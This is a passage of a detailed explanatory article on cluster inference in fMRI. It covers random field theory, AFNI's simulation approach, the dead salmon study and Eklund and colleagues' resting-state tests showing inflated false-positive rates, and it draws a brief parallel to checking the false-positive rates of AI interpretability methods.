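# Real null data and inflated false positives in fMRI cluster inference, with the lesson for AI interpretability

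## What a cluster test on brain scans claims

Cluster inference is a statistical method for deciding which parts of a brain scan show real activity. Researchers use it mainly with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The method counts a patch of brain as active when the patch is larger than noise alone should produce. At its usual setting, it is meant to give a false alarm in no more than 5% of analyses. In *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015) ran the standard software on real scans with no effect to find and got false alarms in far more than 5% of analyses.

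### From blood to a number at each voxel

When neurons in one spot become more active, they use more energy, and nearby vessels bring in more oxygenated blood than the tissue takes up. This raises the magnetic signal from that spot. Soares, Magalhães and colleagues (2016), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, put the change at around 1% of the baseline or less. The signal peaks five or six seconds after a stimulus, returns to baseline at about twelve, dips slightly below it and settles only after 25 to 30 seconds.

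The scanner divides the brain into small boxes called voxels, usually 2 to 4 mm on a side, and records all of them every two or three seconds. A session of several minutes gives each voxel a time series, typically a few hundred numbers long.

In a task experiment, the person in the scanner alternates between a task and rest. Many studies use blocks of 15 to 30 seconds, while others use brief, scattered events. The analyst records the timetable as a series of ones (task on) and zeros (task off). Because the blood response lags behind neural activity, the software convolves this series with a standard response curve, replacing each moment of task with a delayed hump and adding the humps together. The developers of FSL, one of the main analysis packages, call the curve a "blurring-and-delaying" function in their user guide. The result is a regressor, a prediction of how the signal should change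 over time in a voxel that responds to the task.

At each voxel separately, the software then fits the equation

y(t) = β · x(t) + nuisance terms + ε(t)

where y is the measured signal, x the regressor and ε whatever noise remains. The nuisance terms soak up things like head movement and slow scanner drift. The number that matters is β, the strength with which the signal follows the predicted course. One person's scan thus becomes a map of βs. Nothing in the arithmetic requires that the person performed the task. Feed in any timetable at all and the software will return a β for every voxel.

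Most studies want to say something about people in general, so the software warps each brain onto a common template and compares the βs across people, again voxel by voxel. A one-sample t-test asks whether there is activity at this spot. It divides the average β by its standard error:

t = mean(β) / (s / √n)

with s the standard deviation across people and n their number. If 20 people have an average β of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, t is about 2.2, and a one-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.02. A two-sample t-test asks whether two groups differ, say patients and healthy controls, and divides the difference between the two averages by the standard error of that difference.

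### 100,000 tests at once

A p-value of 0.02 would be respectable if there were one voxel. There are a great many. *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* puts the number at roughly 50,000 for a whole brain at 3 mm resolution, and Soares and colleagues speak of more than 100,000 tests in a typical experiment. At that count, a threshold of p < 0.001, which sounds strict, still lets through about 100 voxels by luck. Han, Glenn and Dawson (2019), in *Evaluating Alternative Correction Methods for Multiple Comparison in Functional Neuroimaging Research*, work the sum for a standard template box of 902,629 voxels tested at p < 0.05. They should expect some 45,000 errors, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^902,629, which is 1 for any practical purpose. (The formula treats the tests as independent, and neighbouring voxels are not, but with numbers like these it hardly matters.)

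The usual remedy is to control the familywise error rate (FWER), the probability that an analysis of a whole image with no true effect reports at least one effect. The software's nominal 5% error rate is an FWER, so if 1,000 analyses are run on images of pure noise, about 50 should report an effect. Each of those analyses counts as one error, whether it reports one small false cluster or ten large ones.

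The FWER is therefore different from the share of a study's findings that are false, though people often confuse the two. Mehler points out in *Journal Club on “Cluster Failure”* that an experiment with many strong true activations could have a 70% risk of including at least one false activation and still have only a small proportion of false results. A separate family of corrections targets that proportion, the false discovery rate.

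There are two common ways to hold the FWER at 5%. Voxelwise inference sets one threshold for the statistic, high enough that noise seldom exceeds it anywhere in the brain. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so with 100,000 voxels each must reach p < 0.0000005. This controls the FWER whatever the dependence between voxels, but it is stricter than necessary because neighbouring voxels carry much the same information and the correction counts them as separate chances of a false positive. Random field theory, a branch of mathematics about smooth random images, can give a somewhat lower threshold. Even so, small studies often find nothing with voxelwise inference.

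Cluster inference tests groups of adjoining voxels instead of single voxels. The reasoning is that noise will push one voxel over a moderate threshold fairly often, two adjoining voxels less often, and several hundred adjoining voxels hardly ever. A weak effect spread over a wide area can therefore count as significant even if none of its voxels would pass alone. The method is also popular partly because researchers tend to care more about regions than about individual 3 mm voxels.

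### One image, from smoothing to verdict

Before analysts fit a regression model, the software smooths each person's images by replacing every voxel's value with a weighted average of the values around it. The weights follow a bell curve, whose width at half its height is typically 5 to 10 mm in group studies. Smoothing averages out some noise and compensates for the imperfect alignment between people's brains. It also makes the noise in neighbouring voxels more alike, so chance peaks in the final map appear as clusters rather than isolated specks. A test based on cluster size therefore has to account for how large clusters get by chance.

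The group t-test produces a single map with one statistic per voxel. The analyst then applies the cluster-defining threshold (CDT), which keeps only voxels whose uncorrected p-values fall below a chosen level. The common choices are 0.01 (a z-score of about 2.3) and 0.001 (about 3.1). In a noise-only map of 100,000 voxels, about 1,000 pass the threshold at 0.01 and about 100 at 0.001.

The software then groups surviving voxels that touch each other into clusters and counts the voxels in each. It treats a cluster as too large to be noise if it has at least k voxels, a minimum called the extent threshold. The choice of k depends on the size of the largest cluster in an image with no true effect. If that cluster is smaller than k in 95% of such images, only the other 5% contain any false positives, so the FWER is 5%.

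Woo, Krishnan and Wager (2014), in *Cluster-extent based thresholding in fMRI analyses*, computed k for typical data with 2 mm voxels and a total smoothness of 8.3 voxels (about 17 mm), which includes the smoothness already in the images before any processing. At a CDT of 0.01, a cluster needed more than 1,899 voxels, or about 15 cubic centimetres of brain. That is nearly twice the 995 voxels of an average region in a standard anatomical atlas. At 0.001, a cluster needed more than 520 voxels. The size requirement is higher at 0.01 because a more lenient threshold leaves larger clusters of noise.

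A significant cluster probably contains an effect somewhere, because an image with no effect anywhere would produce a cluster this large at most one time in twenty. The test doesn't show where in the cluster the effect is. Woo and colleagues illustrate this with scans of 33 people who received painful heat. With a CDT of 0.01 and an extent threshold of 611 voxels, two clusters survived, and one of them covered more than eleven anatomical regions, including the thalamus, the insula and parts of the cerebellum. The test supports only the conclusion that pain activates something within that cluster, though a reader of the coloured map would naturally conclude that it activates all of these regions.

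Even that statement depends on k. Researchers can't directly observe how large noise clusters get in a given study, because its data may also contain real effects. The software therefore has to estimate the distribution of noise cluster sizes, and the main packages do this differently.

### Three packages and their defaults

Most of the field relies on three free programs: SPM (Statistical Parametric Mapping), FSL (the FMRIB Software Library) and AFNI (Analysis of Functional NeuroImages). Eklund and colleagues listed their settings as of 2015:

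| Package | Default CDT | Default smoothing | Basis of the cluster p-values |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | 0.001 | 8 mm | random field theory |
| FSL | 0.01 | 5 mm | random field theory |
| AFNI | none | 4 mm | simulated, smoothed Gaussian noise |

All three use parametric tests, which assume a particular mathematical form for the noise. The alternative is a permutation test, which reshuffles group labels or flips signs in the study's own data and records the largest cluster each time.

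The defaults matter because many researchers keep them. Woo and colleagues surveyed 814 fMRI studies from 2010 and 2011, and three quarters of them used cluster inference. Among those with a recognisable CDT, 65% of the 69 FSL papers used 0.01, compared with 7% of the 298 SPM papers. FSL users probably didn't have scientific reasons for a threshold ten times looser. Woo and colleagues could not establish the CDT in 123 papers, although *Guidelines for reporting an fMRI study* recommends reporting both the CDT and the cluster-size threshold.

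### The dead salmon

*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues, 2009) is the best-known demonstration of false positives in brain imaging. The researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. Each photograph appeared for 10 seconds, with 12 seconds of rest between. They then ran a standard analysis in SPM, keeping voxels that passed p < 0.001 in groups of at least three. Of 8,064 voxels, 16 were classed as active, compared with about eight expected by chance, and several of the 16 formed a clump inside the brain cavity. No active voxels remained after correction for the number of tests, whether the researchers controlled the FWER or the false discovery rate, even when they relaxed the permitted rate from 5% to 25%.

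The fault here is the missing correction. A minimum of three or ten voxels resembles an extent threshold, but its error rate was unknown because nobody had calculated it from the size of noise clusters. Skipping the correction was common. When Bennett and colleagues wrote the scan up as a journal article under the same title, they counted the fMRI papers from 2008 that had corrected for multiple comparisons. In the journal *NeuroImage*, 193 of 260 had, and the shares were lower in several other journals. At one conference poster session, 9 of 42 had. They recommended using the corrections that every major package already included.

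That advice assumes the corrections work. A researcher could follow it, apply cluster inference at a corrected 5%, and still report false clusters in 20% or 50% of analyses if real noise forms larger blobs than the software expects. This error is harder to notice than a missing correction, because the output is a properly labelled corrected p-value that even a careful reader has no reason to distrust. The salmon study can't show whether the error occurs, because the corrected tests that came up empty used the height of single voxels, not the size of clusters, and covered only one fish. Checking whether a correction achieves its stated false positive rate requires running it many times on data with no effect and counting the false alarms, as Eklund and colleagues did.

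The same question arises for interpretability methods, which researchers use to work out what an artificial neural network represents or how it computes. These methods may search thousands of internal units for the few that seem to track some concept, much as an fMRI analysis searches voxels. Researchers often check them on ground-truth testbeds, which are networks they build themselves so that they know the correct explanation in advance. Success on a testbed is evidence that a method can find a mechanism its builders put there, but it does not show how often the method would report a mechanism in an ordinary trained network that has none. Without this false-positive rate, a reader cannot tell how much to trust a reported finding.

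## How the test was derived and checked on simulated Gaussian noise

In 1994, *Assessing the significance of focal activations using their spatial extent*, by Karl Friston, Keith Worsley and colleagues, gave a formula for how large clusters of pure noise should become. SPM and FSL compute their cluster p-values from versions of this formula. FSL's version goes back to a review by Flitney and Jenkinson, *Cluster Analysis Revisited*. Later papers revised parts of the argument behind SPM's version, but the full calculation as SPM performs it wasn't documented until *Random field theory-based p-values*, by Ostwald, Schneider and colleagues (2018).

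### From smooth noise to a p-value

The map of z-scores can be pictured as a landscape in which each voxel's height is its z-score. The CDT, converted to a z-score, sets the water level u. Most of the landscape is under water, and the islands are the clusters. The formula should give the probability that at least one island contains k or more voxels when the whole landscape is noise.

Random field theory models this landscape as a Gaussian random field. The height at each point follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and points close together have similar heights. The distance over which they stay similar is the smoothness of the field. Analysts express it as a full width at half maximum (FWHM), which is the width, at half its height, of the bell curve that would turn completely independent noise into noise this smooth. A cube with sides of one FWHM is a resolution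 element, or resel. If the brain has V voxels and the FWHM, measured in voxels, is the same in every direction, the number of resels is

R = V / FWHM³

The expected number of voxels above the water, E[N], is simple to calculate:

E[N] = V · (1 − Φ(u))

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so 1 − Φ(u) is the CDT itself.

The expected number of clusters, E[m], is harder, because no exact formula exists for it. The theory substitutes a quantity called the Euler characteristic, which equals the number of separate pieces, minus the number of handles, plus the number of enclosed hollows. A solid lump scores 1, a doughnut 0 and a tennis ball 2. As the water rises, handles and hollows disappear and only solid lumps remain, so the Euler characteristic becomes a count of clusters. Its expected value does have a formula, which Nichols gives in a follow-up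 also called *Cluster Analysis Revisited*. In three dimensions it is

E[m] ≈ R · (4 ln 2)^(3/2) · (2π)^(−2) · (u² − 1) · exp(−u²/2)

SPM adds smaller terms for the surface and width of the brain, which raise the count somewhat.

Dividing E[N] by E[m] gives the average cluster size. The test also needs the chance of a cluster far larger than average, and a rough geometric argument shows where that comes from. Near its summit, a smooth peak is shaped like a dome. If the summit stands a height h above the water, the radius of the cluster grows with the square root of h, and its volume in three dimensions grows with h^(3/2). In Gaussian noise, the height by which a peak clears a high threshold follows roughly an exponential distribution. The volume raised to the power 2/3 is proportional to that height, so it should follow an exponential distribution too. With n for the number of voxels in a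 cluster, this gives

P(n ≥ k) = exp(−β · k^(2/3))

The constant β sets how quickly large clusters become rare. A distribution of this form has a mean of Γ(5/2) · β^(−3/2), where Γ is the gamma function and Γ(5/2) is about 1.33. Setting this mean equal to E[N]/E[m] and solving for β gives

β = (Γ(5/2) · E[m] / E[N])^(2/3)

What remains is the correction for searching the whole brain. Noise clusters turn up at scattered places, so the theory gives their number a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent rare events. If the average image has E[m] clusters and each has a probability P(n ≥ k) of being large, the number of large clusters is also Poisson, with mean E[m] · P(n ≥ k). The chance of at least one is the corrected p-value:

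p = 1 − exp(−E[m] · P(n ≥ k))

Several of these steps are approximations without a full proof. Friston and colleagues took the size distribution from work that the mathematician Nosko published in 1969 and 1970. Ostwald and colleagues point out that the standard reference book on random fields includes Nosko's result but notes that it came without detailed proofs. The same book describes the Poisson limit for the number of clusters as plausible but never rigorously proven. Researchers therefore could not tell from the mathematics alone how accurate the p-values would be at the thresholds people used, and simulation was a sensible way to find out.

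### A worked example

For example, a brain of 200,000 voxels with noise smoothed to 5 voxels FWHM contains 1,600 resels. For an FWER of 5%, the corrected p-value must equal 0.05, so E[m] · P(n ≥ k) must equal −ln(0.95), or 0.0513. Dividing by E[m] gives the permitted value of P(n ≥ k), and inverting the size distribution gives the threshold k = (−ln P / β)^(3/2).

| Quantity | CDT 0.01 | CDT 0.001 |
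|---|---|---|
| Height u | 2.326 | 3.090 |
| Expected voxels above u, E[N] | 2,000 | 200 |
| Expected clusters, E[m] | 55.1 | 13.5 |
| Average cluster size in voxels | 36.3 | 14.8 |
| β | 0.110 | 0.200 |
| Permitted P(n ≥ k) | 0.00093 | 0.0038 |
| Extent threshold k in voxels | 503 | 147 |

With 2 mm voxels, the two cluster-size thresholds are about 4 and 1.2 cubic centimetres. At the looser CDT, a cluster has to be about 14 times the average size of a noise cluster to be significant, so the result depends on the far tail of the size distribution, where the approximations have the least support.

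Small changes to the formula also matter more at the looser CDT. A cruder version replaces u² − 1 with u², which makes almost no difference when u is large. In this example, the replacement lowers k from 503 to 428 at a CDT of 0.01, and from 147 to 135 at 0.001.

An error in the smoothness estimate has a larger effect. Suppose the noise has an FWHM of 6 voxels but the software estimates 5. At a CDT of 0.01, the analyst would use an extent threshold of 503 voxels instead of the correct 769. By the same formulas, about 22% of noise-only analyses would then report a cluster. At a CDT of 0.001, the same mistake would give about 15%. The false positive rate can therefore be well above its nominal level when the real noise is correlated over only slightly longer distances than the software models.

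### What the formula assumes about the noise

That description starts with the spatial autocorrelation function, the correlation between the noise at two points as a function of the distance d between them. The cluster formula assumes a squared exponential, which has the same bell shape as a Gaussian curve:

ρ(d) = exp(−d² / (4σ²))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the smoothing curve, equal to the FWHM divided by 2.355. With an FWHM of 5 voxels, the correlation is 0.95 between adjoining voxels, 0.25 between voxels 5 apart, and 0.004 between voxels 10 apart. Cox, Chen and colleagues (2017), who maintain AFNI, write in *FMRI Clustering in AFNI* that the main packages all made this assumption.

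The software measures only the short-range part of the correlation curve. According to Nichols, FSL estimates σ from the correlation between neighbouring voxels. SPM uses the variance of the noise's local slope. The assumed formula then gives the correlation at every longer distance. If the real correlation starts out the same but fades more slowly, the noise forms larger clusters but the estimated FWHM hardly changes.

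The standard test also assumes equal smoothness everywhere, because it applies a single k to the whole brain. If smoothness varies, noise clusters are larger in smooth regions, where false positives become more common, and smaller in rough regions, where the test misses real effects. In *Nonstationary cluster-size inference with random field and permutation methods*, Hayasaka, Phan and colleagues describe this problem and examine a version of the test that uses local smoothness to measure each cluster in resels instead of voxels.

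The CDT has to be high enough for the approximations to hold. In *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, Flandin and Friston (2017) stress that the approximations for the number of clusters and their size distribution are correct only in the limit of high thresholds. They consider a CDT of p = 0.001 usually high enough, and their rule of thumb is that the CDT is probably too low if clusters have more than one peak. This is because SPM uses the same expected value for the number of clusters and the number of peaks, which makes sense only if each cluster has one peak. But large clusters in real studies often have several peaks, which SPM lists in its results table.

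The noise must also be smooth relative to the voxel size. The theory describes a continuous field, but the scanner samples it on a grid. Narrow peaks can fall between grid points, so the theory's expected count includes clusters that never appear in the image. Common advice was that an FWHM of three voxels was enough.

Another approximation affects small studies. A group analysis produces a map of t-statistics, which have heavier tails than a normal distribution when the group is small. Ostwald and colleagues note that SPM's cluster-size distribution applies to Gaussian fields, and to t-maps only with many degrees of freedom, which in practice means many people. A refined result for t-maps had existed since 1999, but SPM did not use it.

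Eklund and colleagues point out that voxelwise inference needs neither equal smoothness nor a squared-exponential autocorrelation function. It depends only on whether the highest peak exceeds a threshold. The expected number of very high peaks depends on how steeply the noise varies locally, not on how far values stay elevated around each peak. Voxelwise inference also meets the requirement for a high threshold automatically. In the worked example, the formula for E[m] puts the 5% voxelwise threshold at a z-score of about 4.75, compared with 2.33 for the looser CDT. A voxelwise test still assumes Gaussian noise and adequate smoothing, but it could work well on noise that makes a cluster test fail.

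### Simulating the clusters instead

Another way to find k is to generate noise on a computer and see how large its clusters get. Steven Forman and colleagues proposed this for fMRI in 1995, and AFNI adopted the approach in its program AlphaSim and later in 3dClustSim. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Fill a three-dimensional grid with independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution.
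2. Smooth the grid with a Gaussian kernel until it is as smooth as the noise in the study, and rescale the values so that their variance is 1 again.
3. Apply the CDT and record the size of the largest cluster.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, and choose k so that the largest cluster reaches it in only 5% of the images.

AFNI estimates the smoothness for step 2 from the residuals, the part of each person's signal that the regression model leaves unexplained. Until May 2015, a bug in the rescaling in that step made k slightly too small. The commercial package BrainVoyager follows nearly the same procedure, described in its guide *Usage of the ClusterThresh Plugin*, and lets the user restrict the simulation to a mask of the brain or of one region.

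The simulation counts clusters directly, so it doesn't need the Euler characteristic, Nosko's result or a Poisson approximation. It therefore also works at a low CDT. Because it uses a grid like the scanner's, narrow peaks that fall between grid points are no longer a problem.

Two published studies give examples of the resulting thresholds. *Differentiation between Vergence and Saccadic Functional Activity*, a study of eye movements, used 10,000 iterations of AlphaSim on a grid of 3.4 × 3.4 × 5 mm voxels and obtained a minimum cluster size of 11 voxels for a corrected level of 0.001. *Emotion Regulation and Excess Weight* used a whole-brain mask of 140,825 voxels and a CDT of 0.01, and obtained thresholds of 361 voxels for one comparison and 545 for another. The mask and the CDT were the same, so the difference presumably came from the smoothness estimated for each comparison.

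Extent thresholds from different packages are not directly comparable, because the packages use different rules for which voxels are neighbours. By default, 3dClustSim joined voxels only if they shared a face, which gives each voxel 6 neighbours. SPM also joins voxels that share an edge, for 18 neighbours, and FSL adds those that share a corner, for 26. Cox and colleagues estimate that the choice of rule typically changes the threshold volume by 5 to 20%. It should not affect the error rate as long as the package uses the same rule for the simulation and the real map.

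3dClustSim uses simulation instead of random field theory's approximations, but it keeps two of the theory's assumptions. Smoothing independent noise with a Gaussian kernel produces exactly the squared-exponential autocorrelation function, and using one kernel for the whole grid makes the noise equally smooth everywhere. Agreement between the two methods would show that the theory's approximations were good for this kind of noise, but it would not be independent evidence that brains produce such noise.

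### What the simulated checks found

Eklund and colleagues suggest that researchers rarely validated these methods with real data because fMRI data were expensive to collect. Artificial images also had the advantage that researchers knew whether they contained a signal.

Satoru Hayasaka and Thomas Nichols ran the most thorough early check in 2003, in *Validating Cluster Size Inference*. They simulated smooth noise images, varying the smoothness, the CDT and the degrees of freedom, and compared the random field test with a permutation test, which needs no formula for the size of noise clusters. On Gaussian images, the random field test was generally conservative, meaning that its error rate fell below the nominal 5%, especially when smoothness and the CDT were low. On t-maps, it was also conservative at lower thresholds and performed well only with a high threshold and sufficiently smooth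 images. The permutation test performed well in every setting.

The simulations showed problems with low thresholds and light smoothing, but the errors they found were mostly conservative. A conservative test misses some real effects but does not produce too many false clusters. A researcher who read these results would have had little reason to worry that a CDT of 0.01 might produce far too many false positives.

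Zhang, Nichols and Johnson (2008), in *Cluster Mass Inference Method via Random Field Theory*, ran a similar check on a related test they were developing. Cluster mass adds up how far each voxel in a cluster exceeds the threshold, so it reflects both height and size. They generated 10,000 Gaussian noise images, on grids of 64 × 64 × 30 voxels for the three-dimensional case, and smoothed them with kernels of 2 to 12 voxels FWHM. They tried CDTs of 0.01 and 0.001, and also built t-maps with 14 degrees of freedom from sets of 15 noise images. Their corrected test for cluster mass stayed valid at every level of smoothing. A formula they also derived for cluster size was mostly not valid, so simulation could catch a faulty derivation.

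Silver, Montana and Nichols (2011), in *False positives in neuroimaging genetics using voxel-based morphometry data*, ran the same cluster test on simulated images and on real ones. The real images were anatomical scans of 181 people with mild cognitive impairment, processed to show the amount of grey matter at each voxel. They picked 700 genetic variants that should have no effect on brain structure and tested each for an association with grey matter anywhere in the brain. They repeated the tests with simulated images in place of the scans. The table gives the percentage of variants for which the standard test, at a nominal 5%, found at least one significant cluster.

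| Images | Smoothing | CDT 0.001 | CDT 0.01 | CDT 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, equal smoothness | 6 mm | 0.5% | 1.0% | 13.0% |
| Simulated, equal smoothness | 12 mm | 2.3% | 1.6% | 6.9% |
| Simulated, uneven smoothness | about 6 mm | 5.5% | 11.7% | 35.9% |
| Simulated, uneven smoothness | about 12 mm | 8.2% | 13.0% | 21.9% |
| Real anatomical scans | 6 mm | 10.7% | 23.3% | 47.4% |
| Real anatomical scans | 12 mm | 3.4% | 9.4% | 20.7% |

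On simulated noise of equal smoothness, the test was conservative at the two commonly used CDTs. Its error rate exceeded 5% only at a CDT of 0.05, which is very lenient. When smoothness was uneven, the error rate was 11.7% at a CDT of 0.01 and 6 mm of smoothing. It fell to 0.3% when Silver and colleagues used the version of the test that adjusts for local smoothness.

### An error that the simulations shared

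Researchers could detect the effect of uneven smoothness in these checks because they had put it into the images. Silver and colleagues made the central region of the brain smoother than the regions around it, applied a test that assumed uniform smoothness, and saw the error rate rise. Nobody had similarly varied the shape of the autocorrelation function. Zhang and colleagues assumed in their derivation that this function has a Gaussian shape, and they tested the result on images whose autocorrelation had that shape because the images had been smoothed with a Gaussian kernel.

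Noise can have the same correlation of 0.95 between adjoining voxels as in the worked example, but a correlation of 0.1 instead of 0.004 between voxels 10 apart. An estimate based on adjoining voxels gives an FWHM of 5 in both cases, and so the same k of 503 at a CDT of 0.01. But in the noise with the longer-range correlation, voxels across wide areas rise and fall together. When one of these areas is high, many of its voxels pass the threshold at once and join into one large cluster. More than 5% of such images could contain a cluster of 503 voxels, and no simulation with a Gaussian kernel would show this, because every image it generates has a correlation of 0.004 at that distance.

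Running more simulations estimates the false-positive rate on Gaussian-shaped noise more precisely, but does not show how the test behaves on other noise. With 10,000 images, the standard error of a 5% rate is already only about 0.2 percentage points. The simulations are still useful for random field theory, since they check the Euler characteristic, the size distribution and the Poisson step. For 3dClustSim the check is close to circular. The program sets k so that 5% of its simulated images contain a cluster at least that large, and a second batch generated the same way will give about 5% again unless the program has a bug.

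The study by Silver and colleagues shows how much a check on simulated noise can miss. At a CDT of 0.01 and 6 mm of smoothing, the error rate was 1.0% on simulated noise and 23.3% on real scans of equal smoothness. Real genetic effects could not account for the difference. When the researchers shuffled the genotypes among the participants, which breaks any link between genes and anatomy, the error rate still averaged 24.8% over ten shuffles. Adjusting for local smoothness lowered the rate for the unshuffled data only slightly, to 19.9%.

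Silver and colleagues looked for the cause in the number of clusters. The theory predicted more clusters than the maps contained, and the gap grew as the cluster-defining threshold (CDT) became looser. Overestimating the number of clusters means underestimating their average size, which makes the cluster-size threshold k too small. They suggested that the Euler characteristic might be a poor estimate of the number of clusters at low thresholds, where clusters merge into complicated shapes. That can't be the whole explanation, because the same approximation at the same CDT had produced a conservative test on simulated noise, so the real scans must have differed from the simulated noise in some way that mattered.

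One possible explanation for the inflated rates was that the data were not normally distributed. Grey-matter values lie between 0 and 1, and at 6 mm of smoothing about 45% of voxels failed a normality test that only 5% should fail. Silver and colleagues simulated images at least as non-normal as the scans, but the cluster test stayed conservative at CDTs of 0.001 and 0.01. They then simulated images with the same uneven smoothness as the real scans, and the error rate again stayed below 5%. Combining the two changes did not reproduce the inflated rates either. They concluded that real scans had some feature incompatible with the random field method, but they could not identify it. All their simulated images, even the most elaborate, were random noise smoothed with Gaussian kernels.

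## The test run on real resting-state scans with invented tasks

Real scans contain whatever feature the simulations lacked, so researchers can test the software on them without first identifying that feature. The test requires many scans with no effect to find. Resting-state scans are suitable because the people in the scanner had no assigned task. An analyst can invent a task timetable and run the usual analysis as if everyone had followed it. Any activity that the software links to the timetable is then a false positive.

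The cost of scanning had discouraged such checks until the 1000 Functional Connectomes Project released more than 1,200 anonymized resting-state scans from 33 sites, free for anyone to download.

### Single scans in 2012

Eklund, Andersson and colleagues (2012), in *Does parametric fMRI analysis with SPM yield valid results?*, used 1,484 scans from the project to test SPM. They analysed each person separately, with the familywise error rate set at 5%, and left out two scans with empty brain masks. They invented eight task timetables. Four alternated blocks of task and rest lasting 10, 15, 20 or 30 seconds, and four used events of one to eight seconds, partly randomised. They tried seven levels of smoothing, from 4 to 16 mm.

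If SPM's test were valid, about 5% of the 1,482 scans (74) would have shown activity under any one combination of settings. The actual share ranged from 1% to 70% and depended heavily on the repetition time, the interval between successive brain images. Adolf, Weston and colleagues (2014), in *Increasing the reliability of data analysis of functional magnetic resonance imaging*, list the rates for the 30-second blocks. The table gives the rates from analyses that realigned the images to correct for head movement but did not add movement regressors to the model or adjust for overall brightness.

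| Test and smoothing | All 1,482 scans | Image every 1 s (97 scans) | Image every 2 s (796 scans) | Image every 3 s (214 scans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPM, 4 mm | 37.5% | 67.0% | 38.1% | 19.2% |
| SPM, 8 mm | 27.4% | 53.6% | 27.1% | 12.2% |
| SPM, 16 mm | 21.5% | 41.2% | 22.7% | 8.4% |
| Permutation test, 8 mm | 7.5% | 12.4% | 8.9% | 5.6% |

For all scans together, a valid test should give a rate between 3.9% and 6.1%. The repetition time matters because successive images of a brain resemble each other, and the resemblance is stronger when the images are taken closer together. Two hundred images therefore carry less information than two hundred independent measurements, and the software has to account for this when it computes the uncertainty of β. SPM used an AR(1) model, in which the noise in each image depends directly only on the noise in the previous image, with the same strength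 throughout the brain. Eklund and colleagues concluded that this model was too simple, especially at short repetition times. They also warned that other packages might behave differently.

Adolf and colleagues then analysed 1,465 of the same scans using a method that needs no particular model of how noise develops over time. With 30-second blocks and 8 mm of smoothing, they found activity in 4.2% of the scans. This is roughly the right error rate, which supports the view that SPM's noise model caused the excess false positives.

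A bad noise model for single scans doesn't necessarily invalidate a group study. The usual group t-test uses only each person's β and the spread of βs across people, so an error in the estimated uncertainty of one person's β doesn't affect the test.

In an interview for Discover's *Inflated False Positives in fMRI*, Eklund described a smaller study that he and his co-workers ran before turning to groups. They tested only cluster inference, using all three packages on 396 single scans. The cluster-defining threshold (CDT) had "a very large impact", with more false positives at 0.01 than at 0.001.

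### Building group studies out of resting scans

The 2015 preprint by Eklund and colleagues extended the check to group analyses. It used scans of 396 healthy people with an average age of 21, half of them from Beijing and half from Cambridge. The Beijing scans lasted seven and a half minutes, with an image every two seconds. The Cambridge scans lasted about six minutes, with an image every three seconds. The researchers invented four timetables:

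| Name | Type | Task period | Rest period |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | Blocks | 10 s | 10 s |
| B2 | Blocks | 30 s | 30 s |
| E1 | Events | 2 s | 6 s |
| E2 | Events | 1 to 4 s, random | 3 to 6 s, random |

The durations in E2 are random, but every person got the same random sequence.

Suppose the researchers want to test SPM on a comparison of two groups of 20, with timetable B2 and 6 mm of smoothing. SPM corrects each of the 198 Beijing scans for head movement, warps the brain onto the template, smooths the images and fits a regressor for B2. This gives one map of βs per person. A script shuffles the list of 198 people and puts the first 20 in one group and the next 20 in the other. SPM runs a two-sample t-test on the groups, applies the CDT and gives every cluster a corrected p-value. If any p-value is below 0.05, the run counts as a false positive. The script reshuffles the list for each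 of 1,000 runs, and the share of runs that count as false positives is the estimated FWER.

The two groups differ only by chance, because the script picks them at random from healthy people of similar age. Even if resting brains do something at regular intervals, both groups should do it equally. For a one-sample test, the script draws a single group of 20 or 40 people, and the software tests for average activity. This null hypothesis is stricter, because it holds only if no signal in the resting scans follows the invented timetable consistently across people.

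Each package ran its own recommended processing, including its own methods for removing slow drift and handling the correlation between successive images. The test therefore covers the whole analysis as a researcher would run it, and an error at any step can affect the false positive rate. Every package received the same 1,000 draws, so differences between packages aren't due to which people were drawn.

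Two sets of scans, four timetables, four levels of smoothing (4, 6, 8 and 10 mm), two types of t-test and two sample sizes make 128 combinations. For each combination, the researchers tried voxelwise inference and cluster inference at CDTs of 0.01 and 0.001, running each method in five group-analysis programs (one from SPM, two from FSL and two from AFNI). With 1,000 runs each, they did 1.92 million analyses.

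*Cluster failure* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2016), a larger version published in a journal, added 103 people from Oulu in Finland, for a total of 499. The same multiplication with three sets of scans gives 2.88 million analyses, or about 3 million.

Even a perfectly valid test won't give exactly 50 false positives in every 1,000 runs. The standard error of the estimated rate is

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 1000) ≈ 0.0069

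or about 0.7 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% interval of 3.65% to 6.35%.

There are about 10^42 ways to choose 40 people out of 198, but two draws share about eight people on average. Eklund and colleagues note that this overlap leaves the estimate unbiased. However, it makes the interval somewhat too narrow, because all 1,000 runs depend on the same 198 people, and a different 198 would give a slightly different rate. This affects one-sample tests more. If the 198 people happen to have a slightly positive average β in some region, this chance effect recurs in every draw, whereas in a two-sample test it cancels between the two groups. The overlap could matter for a rate of 7%, but it can't account for rates of 20% or 30% that recur across different sets of scans and timetables.

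### Error rates by setting

Voxelwise inference passed the test, with error rates generally at or below 5% and often well below. AFNI had no dedicated program for voxelwise correction, so the researchers used a Bonferroni correction instead.

Cluster inference mostly failed, and the CDT made the largest difference. At a CDT of 0.01, error rates in the preprint reached 60%. At 0.001 they were much closer to 5%, though many remained above it. The highest rate in *Cluster failure* was 70%. The Oulu scans may explain the rise from 60%, since *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) describes them as more problematic than the scans from the other two sites. The 70% happens to match the highest rate for single scans in 2012, but it comes from clusters in group analyses, where the usual tests don't directly use SPM's estimate of uncertainty for a single person.

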